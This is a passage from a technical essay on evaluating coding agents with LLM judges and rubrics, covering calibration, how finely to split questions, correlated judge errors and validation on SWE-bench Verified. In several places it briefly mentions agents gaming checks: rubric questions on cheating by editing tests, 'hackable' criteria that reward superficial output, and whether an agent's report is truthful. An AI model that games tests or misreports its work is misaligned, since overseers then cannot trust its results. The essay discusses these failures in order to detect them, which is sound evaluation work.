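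3. A third annotator reads both sets of grades and reasons, inspects the work and sets the reference grade.
4. The judge grades the same work with the human rubric. Where it departs from the reference grades, the team adds to its instructions, for example by specifying what evidence it needs or how serious a defect must be. The reference grades stay fixed.

The order matters because it shows which text to change. Suppose an agent adds the hashes and schedules the deletion of the plain text for a later release. If two engineers disagree about whether this passes Q3, the fault is in the reference answer, and no instruction to the judge can fix it. If both engineers pass the attempt and the judge fails it, the judge's instructions should include a note explaining that a scheduled deletion counts.

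On 56 pieces of software, the calibrated judge in *Trace2Eval* agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether the work was at least partly usable, compared with 92.9% for the human annotators. But its agreement on the exact grades was only 0.17 on the kappa scale, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.54 for the annotators. A high percentage is easy to reach when nearly everything gets the same grade. If two graders each called 95% of the work usable at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time.

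The judge and the annotators differed widely on whether the code runs, with the judge scoring 0.29 and the annotators 0.76. The annotators' figures benefit from the third annotator having seen their grades. The annotators' own agreement with each other was only 0.34, so the human rubric would have benefited from more work before anyone adjusted the judge.

An evaluator should also test the finished instructions on attempts that weren't used to write them. *Trace2Eval* seems to have used the same 56 pieces for both purposes, which would make the judge look better than it is. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two sets apart. It fixes the rubric's wording, requires the judge to cite evidence that can be checked against the text, and uses 200 labelled examples to correct for strictness or leniency. It then applies the result unchanged to new texts. With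 GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with human essay grades was 0.71 on a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more heavily, compared with 0.44 when the model simply gave a score. Essays are very different from code, but a separate test set is just as necessary when grading code.

More instructions don't always improve a judge. When Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf written guidance on banking conventions, it found more of the real faults but also raised more false alarms, and its F1 didn't clearly change. For a rubric with several gating questions, the extra false alarms outweigh the benefit, because a false alarm on any one of those questions can fail a sound submission.

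The people who set the reference verdicts need better evidence than the judge has, and they shouldn't see the judge's answers first. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) applies this principle to a model adjudicator. The adjudicator sees the maintainers' reference patch and tests, which the judges never see, but not the judges' verdicts or the test results. It is told that a patch can be correct even if it differs from the reference. The paper is about judge error that varies with the agent's version, which is a good reason to label some of each new agent's attempts and recheck the judge.

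## How finely to divide the task

A judge makes some errors because a question covers too much. Q5 in the token task, for example, covers the admin page, the log and the export job. The evaluator could split Q5 into three questions, one for each place, or replace all the questions with a single grade for the whole migration.

Existing rubrics differ widely in how finely they divide a task. DevAI has about 7 requirements per task, the rubrics of Gerek and colleagues have a median of 10 questions, sudo L7 has about 21 per task, and PaperBench averages 416. Part of the difference comes from the size of the work, since replicating a paper takes an expert at least several days, and the rest comes from choices about where to stop dividing.

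### What smaller questions gain and lose

Smaller questions are usually easier to judge, because the judge has less evidence to find and weigh. They also allow partial credit. Under the current Q5, an agent that missed only the log gets the same "no" as an agent that missed all three places. If Q5 were split into three questions, the first agent would earn credit for the admin page and the export job, and the owners could see that the log still needs work.

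Another way to give partial credit is to keep one question and let the judge answer "partial". *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of reports written by research agents, found that agreement between model judges and people fell from an F1 of 0.72–0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts to 0.53–0.57 with a middle option. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a random guess is right about half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. But the middle option didn't make it easier to tell good reports from bad ones, so three yes-or-no questions are probably the safer choice for Q5.

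More questions also cost more, because someone has to write and check a reference answer for each one, and the judge has to answer each one for every attempt. PaperBench's judge costs about 16 cents per leaf. To save money, Starace and colleagues tried merging everything below the third level of a rubric's tree, so that the judge gave each merged entry a single score between 0 and 1. On the one submission they report, this cut the cost of grading tenfold and barely changed the total score. They call the result preliminary and also saw cases where the method worked badly. A similar total is weak evidence that the method works, because errors in different entries can cancel out. Merged entries also no longer show which part failed.

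Once a rubric covers the important decisions, most further questions will be minor, and judges seem to find minor questions harder. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,793 cases from a benchmark of research reports. The verdicts matched in 74% of the cases where the question was rated nice to have, and in 81% of the others. The gap is modest, but it means a longer rubric can add noise as well as detail.

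The most serious loss from splitting a question is context. Suppose an evaluator splits Q1 into three questions: whether the code imports a hashing library, whether it hashes each token, and whether it saves the result. Attempt C, which used bcrypt, would pass all three, although its choice of hash locks every customer out. Each answer would be correct, but none of the questions covers whether the hash suits the job.

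### How splitting a question changes the score

Splitting a question can also change the ranking of attempts by accident. Attempt A left the readable tokens in the database and failed only Q3. Suppose a new attempt, D, failed only Q5, because its agent missed the admin page, the log and the export job. The evaluator then splits Q5 into three questions and gives each the original weight of 2, which raises the total weight from 18 to 22.

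| Attempt | Q5 as one question | Q5 as three questions of weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15/18 = 0.83 | 19/22 = 0.86 |
| D | 16/18 = 0.89 | 16/22 = 0.73 |

The split moved D from ahead of A to behind it, although neither attempt changed. It did so by raising these three places' share of the score from 11% to 27%. An evaluator who thinks they deserve 27% should set that weight openly. Otherwise, the three new questions should split the old weight equally, at 2/3 each. The scores of A and D then stay as they were before the split, and an attempt that missed only the log gets 17.33/18 = 0.96.

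A tree avoids this problem if the evaluator puts the new questions under the old one, because the old question keeps its weight. If PaperBench's largest rubric were a flat list with equal weights, the leaves about completed runs would make up 92% of the score.

Splitting a gating question carries a different risk, because each additional question gives an imperfect judge another chance to answer "no" wrongly. With a perfect judge, it makes no difference whether an attempt must pass Q5 or all three of its parts. But at the 7.9% rate of wrong failures in *ShellBench*, splitting each of six gating questions into three would lower a perfect attempt's chance of passing from 61% to 23% (0.921¹⁸), if errors are independent. The chance would stay at 61% only if the smaller questions were so much easier to judge that the rate of wrong failures fell to 2.7%.

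The agent's own failures add up in the same way. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 75 writing and planning requests with about 21 criteria each, where a response passes only if it meets them all. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 40.4% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 4.9%. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 96% of the time would pass 42% of tasks (0.96²¹), and a model that met each one 87% of the time would pass 5%. A model that meets most criteria can therefore fail nearly every task when a fine rubric requires all of them. sudo L7 limits this effect by making fewer than a third of its questions gating.

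### Why a hundred questions may be no better than ten

An average of many verdicts should be steadier than an average of a few, because random errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on whether the judge's errors on different questions are related.

Suppose the judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, and wrong passes are as common as wrong failures. The error in a single verdict then has a variance v of 0.1. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of r, the error in the average of n equally weighted verdicts has this variance:

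v[(1 − r)/n + r]

The formula comes from adding the n variances, each equal to v, and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv, then dividing the sum by n². The first term in the brackets shrinks as the rubric grows, but the second stays the same. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the score.

| Correlation between errors | Standard error with 10 questions | Standard error with 100 questions |
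|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (independent) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| r = 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

If errors on different questions are independent, going from ten questions to a hundred cuts the standard error of the score by more than two-thirds. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the extra ninety questions hardly help. A hundred such questions give a score about as precise as three independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.17.

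The value 0.3 is an illustration, and the true correlation depends on the rubric and the judge. Some correlation is likely, though, because a single misreading of the task or the code can produce several wrong verdicts. Splitting one decision into many questions increases the correlation, while adding a question about a different decision is more likely to provide new evidence. Adding questions also won't average out errors that are all in the same direction.

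### Experiments that point in different directions

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges with planted errors. A model takes the transcript or final report of a research agent and alters one step or passage so that it contains a known mistake. Two annotators check each pair of versions. The judge scores both, and it succeeds only if the original gets the higher score. In one condition the judge assesses the whole transcript or report, and in the other it assesses individual steps or passages. These are the shares of planted errors that four judges detected when they scored several general qualities, such as relevance and faithfulness to the evidence:

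| Judge | Whole transcript | Single steps | Whole report | Single passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

The closer look did better in all 16 comparisons, eight with a rubric and eight without, by 2.8 to 34.3 percentage points.

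Ties probably account for a good part of the gap, because a judge fails when it gives both versions the same score. Qwen3-32B never scored an original transcript above its altered version. Random guessing would have done so fairly often, so the model must have given many pairs the same score. A single small flaw in a long transcript may not be enough to change an overall grade. The experiment therefore shows only that overall grades are insensitive to small flaws, not that they are wrong about quality.

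It also divided the attempt, while a rubric divides the task. It tested the effect of the scoring qualities in a separate comparison, and the results were mixed. On reports, the qualities helped every judge. For example, they raised GPT-5.4's detection rate on single passages from 34.8% to 55.3%. On transcripts, however, they lowered Qwen3-32B's rate on single steps from 34.3% to 21.4%. Judges caught some faults, such as shallow reflection and a report that strayed from the topic, better when they judged the whole attempt.

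Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, varied the questions instead. The material was a set of health queries from OpenAI's HealthBench, each with a physician's answer and a deliberately bad one. Several judges from the Qwen family scored both answers at four levels of detail:

1. No rubric, just a single score.
2. Five general qualities, such as accuracy and completeness.
3. A set of 37 criteria that many queries share.
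4. Criteria that physicians had written for the particular query.

The judges preferred the physician's answer most often when they used criteria specific to the query. With coarser criteria, they often passed both answers on every criterion, which produced many ties.

The design favours the most specific level, though. A model wrote each bad answer to satisfy the criteria of other, randomly chosen queries, so the answer was likely to miss the points that mattered for the query it was meant to answer. The specific criteria also differed from the others in content, so their number may have had little to do with the result. There weren't especially many of them, since HealthBench has about ten per conversation (48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, by Mehta and colleagues' count).

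*Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, by contrast favours leaving the task undivided. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of getting a model to reproduce experts' grades. In the simplest, the judge received the whole scoring guide and returned one grade. For essays and for replies to harmful requests, they also had a model break the guide into six or nine smaller criteria, and a program set the weights. For two sets of biology tasks, they tried calling the judge separately for each required item. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the grading scale for three of the five judges.

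| Material | Method of division | GPT-4.1, one grade / divided | GPT-4o mini, one grade / divided | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one grade / divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Six weighted criteria | 13.4 / 13.6 | 12.9 / 16.7 | 13.6 / 18.0 |
| Replies to harmful requests | Nine weighted criteria | 9.8 / 23.5 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 13.3 / 38.7 |
| Written biology answers | One call per item | 12.0 / 14.4 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 26.3 / 15.5 |
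| Agents ordering DNA online | One call per item | 3.8 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 13.1 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

On essays and harmful requests, the single grade was closer to the experts' grades for all five judges, although GPT-4.1's difference on essays was negligible. On the biology answers, separate calls helped the three smaller models and hurt GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, but there were only 48 answers, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The DNA task is the closest to grading a coding agent, because the judge reads a record of an agent's work, and the single grade did better on it with all five judges.

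None of the material was code, and the comparison on essays favored the single-grade judge. The experts had given each essay one overall grade, using the same guide as that judge, while the other judge had to reach the grade by adding up six criteria. Its weights were a further handicap. The program had tuned them on 85 artificial examples, and Dev and colleagues suspect that they fitted those examples too closely. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, which lacked the extended reasoning of newer ones.

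*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested whether judges were more accurate when they compared a whole answer with a reference or split it into separate claims first, and found that the better method varied by dataset. Judging the whole answer was more accurate by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, and by 1.75 to 7.0 points on QAMPARI, where the answers are long lists. Splitting was more accurate on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Splitting may have done worse on ASQA and QAMPARI because a judge checking an answer claim by claim can easily miss what the answer leaves out. A rubric has an advantage here because its questions come from the task and can cover omissions.

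### Ten questions or twenty-three on the same patches

Only one of these experiments used code. Gerek and colleagues tried three rules for how many questions their agent should write, using the 44 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from sphinx, a documentation tool. Under one rule, the agent chose the number. The other two set a target based on L, the number of lines that the reference patch adds or removes. A judge then graded the same 545 patches with each set of rubrics.

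The comparison between rubrics uses AUROC, the chance that a rubric scores a random patch that passed the tests above a random patch that failed them on the same task. Guessing gives 0.5, and AUROC can be calculated only for the 32 tasks that had both passing and failing patches.

| Rule for the number of questions | Average | Range | AUROC | Verdicts that changed on regrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
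| The agent decides | 12.3 | 10–16 | 0.754 | 5.4% |
| 8 + 6 ln L | 22.8 | 9–39 | 0.754 | 5.0% |
| min(60, round(8 + L/12)) | 10.4 | 9–19 | 0.751 | 3.7% |

Rubrics with more than twice as many questions were no better at separating good patches from bad. Gerek and colleagues chose the last rule, which produced the shortest rubrics, the steadiest verdicts, and the closest match between rubric length and the size of the change. The regrading covered only the reference patches, on which most verdicts are clear, so the last column is weak evidence about ordinary attempts.

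The formula for correlated errors probably explains this. Half of these reference patches changed fewer than eight lines, and an agent that has to write twenty questions about such a small fix will probably keep asking about the same few lines.

However, the test covers only one project, and no reference patch changed more than 107 lines. With 32 tasks, it could also have missed a modest difference; in the later main study, the 95% margin for sphinx was about ±0.05. The test also compared only ten questions with twenty-three, so it can't show whether one question, or four hundred, would have done as well.

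### What could reconcile the results

The experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because each experiment changed something different. *Time to REFLECT* focused the judge more closely on the altered text. *RubricRAG* made the questions more specific to the case. RAND replaced an overall essay grade with a sum of grades for its parts, although the experts had graded each essay as a whole. The sphinx test changed little except the number of questions, which had almost no effect.

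A plausible common explanation is that division helps when a smaller question leads the judge to evidence it would otherwise miss. A judge that gives the token migration one grade might never open the export job, whereas a question that names the export job makes the judge look there. Splitting Q1 into questions about the import, the call and the saved result adds no evidence, because the judge has to read those lines to answer Q1 anyway.

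*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research on essay scoring and instruction following. In that research, using a separate call for each criterion tended to make model judges agree more closely with people, but more complex rubrics had the opposite effect. These results are compatible, because an evaluator can ask about each criterion separately and still keep the rubric short.

The judge's strength may matter too. In RAND's biology answers, only the smaller models gained from separate calls, and Starace and colleagues expect that rubrics can become coarser as judges improve. But in *Time to REFLECT*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained as much from the closer look as the small Qwen models did, so a capable judge can still overlook a detail in a long transcript. None of these experiments compared an overall grade, a short rubric and a long one on the same coding attempts, with engineers'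 verdicts as the standard, so for code the explanation remains a reasonable guess.

### When to stop dividing

PaperBench's rule that an expert should be able to check each leaf of the rubric in under 15 minutes works well as an upper limit. If an expert needs an hour to check a leaf, the judge will probably have trouble with it too. But the rule sets no lower limit, and most of PaperBench's leaves are far smaller than it requires. Starace and colleagues' cost estimate allows 12 hours for a person to grade a submission, or less than two minutes per leaf on an average rubric.

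Mehta and colleagues set the lower limit at "maximum viable atomicity", which means the evaluator should divide the task into the smallest units that are still meaningful. They warn that if every question tests literally one thing, the score stops tracking quality, and an agent can earn credit for wrong work that looks right. Attempt C's perfect marks on the three fragments of Q1 are an example. They base the rule on their experience writing rubrics and ran no experiment that isolates its effect.

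It also leaves open what counts as meaningful. For the token task, a good test is whether the owners would care about the answer on its own. Even if everything else were perfect, they would want to know that the log still records readable tokens, but they wouldn't care that the code imports a hashing library.

An evaluator could also check whether two questions overlap by using the edits with which Mehta and colleagues calibrate their judge. In their method, the person who wrote a criterion edits a response so that the correct verdict flips, then confirms that the judge's verdict flips too. If every realistic edit that flips the answer to one question also flips the answer to another, and vice versa, the two questions should probably be merged.

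The formula from the sphinx test, N = min(60, round(8 + L/12)), is useful when an agent writes the rubrics and needs a target number of questions. It gives 9 questions for a patch that changes 7 lines and 18 for one that changes 120, and it reaches its limit of 60 at about 620 lines. The 500 rubrics in the main study had between 8 and 24 questions, so the limit never applied.

Lines of code are a crude measure of how many decisions a task contains. Renaming a function throughout a project could change 600 lines without any hard choices, yet the formula would give a target of 58 questions. The token migration might change 60 lines, for a target of 13 questions, and involve at least eight decisions. The formula also needs a reference patch. New work doesn't have one, so the evaluator can count the decisions directly instead.

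An evaluator can also start with a long list of questions and cut it. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a method called CalibratedRubric, which removes the questions on which several judges disagree. The shorter rubrics agreed better with human labels. But judges can disagree on a question because it is hard or because it is badly written. Q8, on whether the report is truthful, requires comparing two long texts and might well be among the first to go. An evaluator should therefore try to rewrite an important question before removing it.

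By these rules, the token rubric needs only one change. Q5 should become three questions with a weight of 2/3 each, because the judge has to look for the admin page, the log and the export job in different files, and the owners would have to fix each one separately. Q1 should stay whole. The rubric then has ten questions and the same total weight of 18.

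## Testing whether a rubric score means what it claims

Attempt A still scores 15/18 = 0.83 on the revised token rubric. That figure is useful only if the questions cover what the owners need and the judge answered them correctly. An evaluator can test both before anyone acts on the score.

### Errors in the questions and errors in the verdicts

Gerek and colleagues base their tests on a model of what the score measures. Every task has a *requirement population*, which contains each property the task demands of a patch, weighted by importance. The requirements and weights are those that a maintainer who knows the repository would set, though nobody ever writes out the whole population. Because their judge reads only the task description and the patch, they limit the population to properties it can decide from those two texts. They want to measure S\*, the weighted share of the population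 that a patch satisfies. A rubric is a sample from the population, and its score S estimates S\*.

The estimate can go wrong in two ways. *Item-sampling error* comes from the choice of questions, when a rubric leaves out requirements or demands things the task doesn't require. *Rating error* comes from wrong verdicts. If S′ is the score the same rubric would give with every verdict correct, the total error is the sum of the two:

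S − S\* = (S′ − S\*) + (S − S′)

Suppose the ten token questions were the whole population, so A's true score is 0.83. A rubric without Q3 would give A 15/15 = 1.00, an item-sampling error of +0.17. If the judge then wrongly failed A on Q1, the score would drop to 12/15 = 0.80, a rating error of −0.20. The final score would be only 0.03 below the true score, even though the rubric left out the question A really failed and the judge failed A on one it should have passed.

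Psychologists have long known of similar problems in educational tests. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to validity. One is *construct underrepresentation*, where a test leaves out an important part of what it should measure, as a token rubric without Q3 does. The other is *construct-irrelevant variance*, where scores also depend on something the test isn't meant to measure.

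The second threat can make a test too hard or too easy. A science test with difficult prose is too hard for poor readers who know the science, and a rubric question that requires a column called `token_hash` is too hard for an agent that chose another name. A reading test is too easy for someone who already knows the passage, and one Django task was too easy for GPT-5.2 because it recalled the version history. A judge's errors are also part of this threat if they follow a pattern, such as favouring long reports, whereas random errors mainly make the score less repeatable.

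Messick also argues that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The same rubric score might be good evidence that one patch is closer to finished than another, but poor evidence that either is safe to deploy. Gerek and colleagues define a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch meets 80% of the weighted requirements in the sample, not as the probability that the patch passes its tests or the share of the work that is done.

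### Grading again, then rewriting the rubric

The evaluation covered all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 7,291 patches from fifteen systems submitted between June 2024 and December 2025. Each patch had already passed or failed the tests. An agent wrote one rubric per task, and GPT-5.4 judged each patch once.

The repeatability test used 100 tasks and four patches for each: the reference patch and the lowest-, middle- and highest-scoring agent patches. The judge graded each patch five times with the same rubric. The rubric-writing agent then independently produced three new rubrics for each task, and the judge graded the patches with those.

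| | Same rubric, graded again | Newly written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation in a patch's score (standard deviation) | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement between two rankings of the four patches (Kendall's τ, where 1 is the same order and −1 the reverse) | 0.960 | 0.73–0.75 |
| Tasks on which the order stayed exactly the same | 63 of 100 | 33–37 of 100 |

Rewriting the rubric changes the score four times as much as regrading the patch, so regrading repeatedly reduces only the smaller error. Averaging the scores from four separately written rubrics would halve the larger error if the rubrics' errors are independent, and writing them would cost about a dollar per task. But rubrics written by the same model may well share some blind spots, which averaging can't remove.

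The judge whose grades varied little on regrading also read the same short text every time. A judge that runs the code might find different evidence each time. *Trace2Eval* allows for this by repeating the whole process three times. In each run, agents collect new evidence by analysing and running the code before the judge gives its grades.

### Grading work that is known to be good

The reference patches passed the tests and the projects' maintainers accepted them, so a good rubric should give them scores close to 1. They averaged 0.814 on their own rubrics, with a median of 0.880. Only 59 of the 500 satisfied every question, and 47 scored below 0.5. Their lowest average was 0.750, on the file-change questions, which check what code a patch edits.

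A reference patch can lose a point because the question asks for something unnecessary, because the patch has a shortcoming, or because the judge is wrong. The averages don't separate these causes, but reading a single rubric often reveals which one applies. In django-10914, the task about default permissions for uploaded files, the reference patch scores 16/21 = 0.76. All five missing points come from three questions that ask for updates to documentation and tests. Two of these questions have a weight of 2, although the agent's instructions limit such questions to 1. SWE-bench stores the developers' test changes separately from the reference patch, so no reference patch could earn the points for a test.

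An evaluator without a reference patch can build two of the different solutions they considered while writing the questions and grade both. If either loses a point, the evaluator should be able to explain why.

Grading reference patches only catches rubrics that are too strict. A rubric with one trivial question would give every reference patch full marks, so an evaluator also has to grade some bad work.

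### Whether good patches score above bad ones

A score should also agree with other measures of the same thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, includes such agreement among the kinds of evidence for validity. Gerek and colleagues compare their scores with test results and measure the agreement by AUROC, the statistic from the sphinx experiment. For a task with m passing and n failing patches, it is

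AUROC = (W + T/2) / (mn)

where W is the number of pairs in which the passing patch scores higher than the failing one, and T is the number of ties. Suppose two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.7, and two failing ones score 0.7 and 0.5. The passing patch wins three of the four pairs and ties one, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that gives the same number.)

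Of the 500 tasks, 400 had both passing and failing patches. Of the rest, 35 were solved by every system and 65 by none. The rubric's AUROC averaged 0.826 across the 400 tasks (95% interval 0.805 to 0.847). It scored every passing patch above every failing one on 109 of them (27%), and did no better than chance on 35 (9%).

Three findings help in interpreting the average:

- It hardly depends on which rubric the agent happened to write. With the three new sets of rubrics it was 0.842, 0.842 and 0.818, although results on single tasks moved more.
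- Tuning the agent's instructions doesn't seem to have inflated it. The 85 tasks used for tuning had a lower AUROC (0.760) than the other 415 (0.838).
- The questions about cheating and needless disruption reached only 0.583 by themselves, while each of the other three kinds reached 0.76 or 0.77. A patch can leave the tests alone and avoid unrelated changes without fixing the bug.

The last finding is a reason not to delete questions just because they don't predict test results. Q8 in the token rubric, on whether the report is truthful, would probably also have a low AUROC, because an agent can write an honest report about a migration that doesn't work. The owners would still want to know that the report was honest.

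Since some of SWE-bench Verified's tests are faulty, even a perfect rubric wouldn't reach an AUROC of 1 here. AUROC also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If every passing patch scored 0.51 and every failing one 0.50, it would be 1, the same as if they scored 1 and 0.

### Ranking agents by their failures

People often use benchmarks to compare agents, so the ranking of agents needs to be checked separately. An agent's average score over all its patches would mostly reflect its pass rate, because passing patches score higher. Gerek and colleagues therefore ranked the fifteen agents by the average score of only their failing patches, 3,606 in total. Since all these patches failed the tests, any difference in their rubric scores is information the test results don't provide.

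This ranking almost matched the ranking by pass rate, with a Spearman correlation of 0.968, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was still 0.950 when failing patches were compared only with others on the same task, and 0.914 on the 42 tasks that every system failed, so the match was not just a result of the systems failing on different tasks.

One explanation for the correlation is that better agents get closer to a correct fix even when they fail, and individual test results partly support this. Near misses, which pass some of the tests they were meant to fix or pass all of them but break something else, rose from 3.8% of failures for the weakest system to 29.8% for the strongest. But better agents may also write more convincing code, and this judge can only read the code, not run it. The correlation was just as high among the 2,999 patches that passed none of the tests they were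 meant to fix, and for those patches the test results can't show whether one was closer to correct than another.

In the same comparison, the weakest system's passing patches scored on average 0.480 higher than its failing ones. For the strongest system, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and passed 79.2% of the tasks, the gap was only 0.062. Some of that system's failures may be the fault of the tests, since OpenAI's audit found many faulty tests among the tasks that a strong model kept failing. Even so, the score barely separates the system's good patches from its bad ones, and current agents are stronger still. Before using such a score, an evaluator should check that it works on attempts by the agents in question, because good results on a mixed pool from 2024 and 2025 aren't enough to show that it does.

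### Where the rubric and the tests disagree

Passing patches had an average rubric score of 0.836 and failing ones 0.513, but the two groups overlap. Among the failing patches, 645 (17.9%) scored at least as high as the average passing patch, while 289 passing patches (7.8%) scored no higher than the average failing one. Four cases show that these disagreements between score and outcome can have very different causes, but Gerek and colleagues don't estimate how common each cause is.

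The test for django-16667 requires an output that the issue never mentions. The bug is that a web form crashes when someone submits an extremely large year. Django already had a fallback for other invalid dates, which returns the numbers as the user entered them, and thirteen of the fifteen systems extended it to large years. The developers' fix returns "0-0-0" instead, and the test checks for exactly that text. None of the fifteen patches passes, although nine of them score 1.0 on the rubric.

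The rubric is more sensible than the test here, but it is biased toward one solution. Two of its nine questions require the existing fallback, so the reference patch loses 5 of 22 points and scores 0.77. The agent that wrote the rubric apparently favored the same solution as most of the agents that attempted the task. When models write both the rubric and the patches, a perfect score can partly reflect a tendency the models share.

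In one patch for the Django issue django-14122, the rubric caught a regression that the tests missed. Django lets a programmer give each kind of record a default sort order. In some grouped queries, Django also grouped by the fields of that default order, and the issue asks for this to stop. The patch stopped Django from grouping by the fields of any sort order, including one that the programmer explicitly asks for. It passed the tests because they use only the default order. One rubric question covers explicit orders, and the judge correctly answered no. The patch scored 0.083, against 0.958 for the reference patch.

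But that question accounts for only 3 of the rubric's 24 points. Two others, worth 6 points in total, describe the developers' mechanism. Gerek and colleagues concede that "yes" would have been a defensible answer to three more, worth 7 points in total. If the first two were removed and the other three answered "yes", the patch would score 9/18 = 0.50. The low score reflects a real fault but makes it look much worse than it is.

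**The code can't be imported.** In astropy-8707, the issue asks for two functions in an astronomy library to accept raw bytes as well as text. One patch adds this but leaves a stray fragment of code in another file, so Python can't load the module and the tests never start. The patch scores 0.943 because the rubric's questions cover the requested functions but not whether the changed files are valid Python. The judge could have noticed the fragment, which is visible in the patch, but a syntax checker would have found it quickly without the project's full environment. It makes sense to run one before the judge grades the patch.

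**The judge grades the same change inconsistently.** In django-10914, twelve patches change the default permission to the same value as the reference patch does. Four of the nine questions, worth 11 of 21 points, depend entirely on that change. The judge answered yes to all four for five of the patches and no to all four for the other seven. The twelve patches' scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.81. Even the four patches mentioned earlier, which make no other changes, didn't all get the same score. The judge can't see the storage code that applies the setting, so it may have made different assumptions about that code for different patches.

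This is compatible with a typical variation of 0.020 on regrading because the variation is concentrated in a minority of patches. Of the 400 regraded patches, 275 got exactly the same score all five times. An average over mostly stable patches can hide a few whose scores change completely, so an evaluator should also look at the largest differences. Grading several patches that make the same change is another good way to find these unstable scores.

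### When the rubric rejects what the tests accept

Raghavendra and colleagues estimated how often a rubric's objections are useful. On 100 tasks, they took the patches that passed the developers' tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. They used GPT-5 to compare the rubric's objections with the task description, the tests and the reference patch, and to label each rejection as useful or not. By these labels, 54% of the rejections were useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause of the bug or failed to handle an unusual case. The other 46% came from faults such as over-specified or redundant questions and conflicts with the tests.

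One of their examples resembles django-14122. Django was reporting that certain grouped queries were sorted when they weren't. A patch made the report correct by deleting the query's sort order, including any order the programmer had asked for. The patch passed every test but scored low on the rubric.

The 54% is only a rough figure because GPT-5 had also been the judge, at a lower reasoning setting, and so was partly assessing its own judgments. But if about half of such objections are sound, a low score on a patch that passes its tests justifies having an engineer read the patch, but not rejecting it automatically.

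### What the validation leaves open

Gerek and colleagues consider three claims supported: scores repeat when the rubric stays the same, passing patches tend to score above failing ones on the same task, and the ranking by failing patches agrees with the ranking by pass rate. They don't claim that, beyond agreeing with tests, the score measures how fully a patch meets its requirements. Pass-or-fail labels can show that higher scores tend to mean better patches, but not whether a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is as large an improvement as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9.

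They consider their evidence, a handful of cases, only partial support for the claim that the questions are fair and complete and the verdicts correct. They also can't rule out that the models remembered the developers' fixes, because all the tasks were public before the rubric-writing model was trained. The score doesn't depend only on resemblance to the reference patch, though. AUROC was 0.872 for passing patches that resembled it and 0.763 for those that didn't. The study doesn't show whether the results hold for other programming languages, larger changes or other judges.

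One proposal is to have engineers rank several patches for each task by how close each is to a finished solution. These rankings would check the order of failing patches without relying on the tests, but not the distances between scores.

### Looking for faults in the rubric itself

All these checks need attempts to grade, but an evaluator can find some faults earlier by reading the rubric. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) lists faults to look for. Three experts criticised 85 rubrics in four rounds and revised the list until further rubrics revealed nothing new. The current version of the paper, titled *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, lists nine types of failure. The examples here come from the token task.

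| Failure type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A vague term with nothing to interpret it by | "Is the hashing code of high quality?" |
| Ungrounded verification | A fact to check, but no means of checking it | "Do all existing tokens work?", with no token to try |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one question | "Does the agent hash the tokens and delete the plain text?" |
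| Missing criteria | A requirement that no question covers | Nothing about whether existing tokens still work |
| Rigid | A narrower demand than the task makes | "Is there a `token_hash` column?" |
| Redundant criteria | Two questions about the same behaviour | "Is the plain text gone?" and "Is the database free of readable tokens?" |
| Hackability | Full marks for something superficial | "Does the report have a section called Testing?" |
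| Misaligned | A goal that nobody requested | "Does the agent upgrade the web framework?" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points that can make up for a central failure | Q7 with a higher weight than Q3 |

The list fits the two threats Messick described. Missing criteria are a case of underrepresentation. Rigid questions make a task too hard, and hackable ones make it too easy, for reasons unrelated to quality. The first three types on the list mostly lead to wrong or inconsistent verdicts.

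Qi and colleagues then tested whether such faults show up in measurements of a rubric. They took 60 expert-written rubrics, some for professional office work and some for command-line tasks, and damaged each in known ways. For example, a model made rubrics rigid by rewriting a set share of their questions to demand one exact format or method, and a program deleted questions to leave criteria missing. They then calculated 17 measurements for each damaged rubric, such as the number of questions, how much the questions overlap, and how relevant and essential they are to the task. GPT-5.5 supplied the ratings.

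Using these measurements, a simple classifier correctly identified which of eight faults a rubric had 75.0% of the time. A strong language model asked to name the fault directly was right 56.7% of the time, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Weighting was tested separately.

Some of the detailed results are more useful to an evaluator than the overall accuracy:

- Deleting questions left the remaining ones looking as good as before. The clearest trace was a shorter list, and an evaluator who has only the damaged rubric doesn't know how long it should be.
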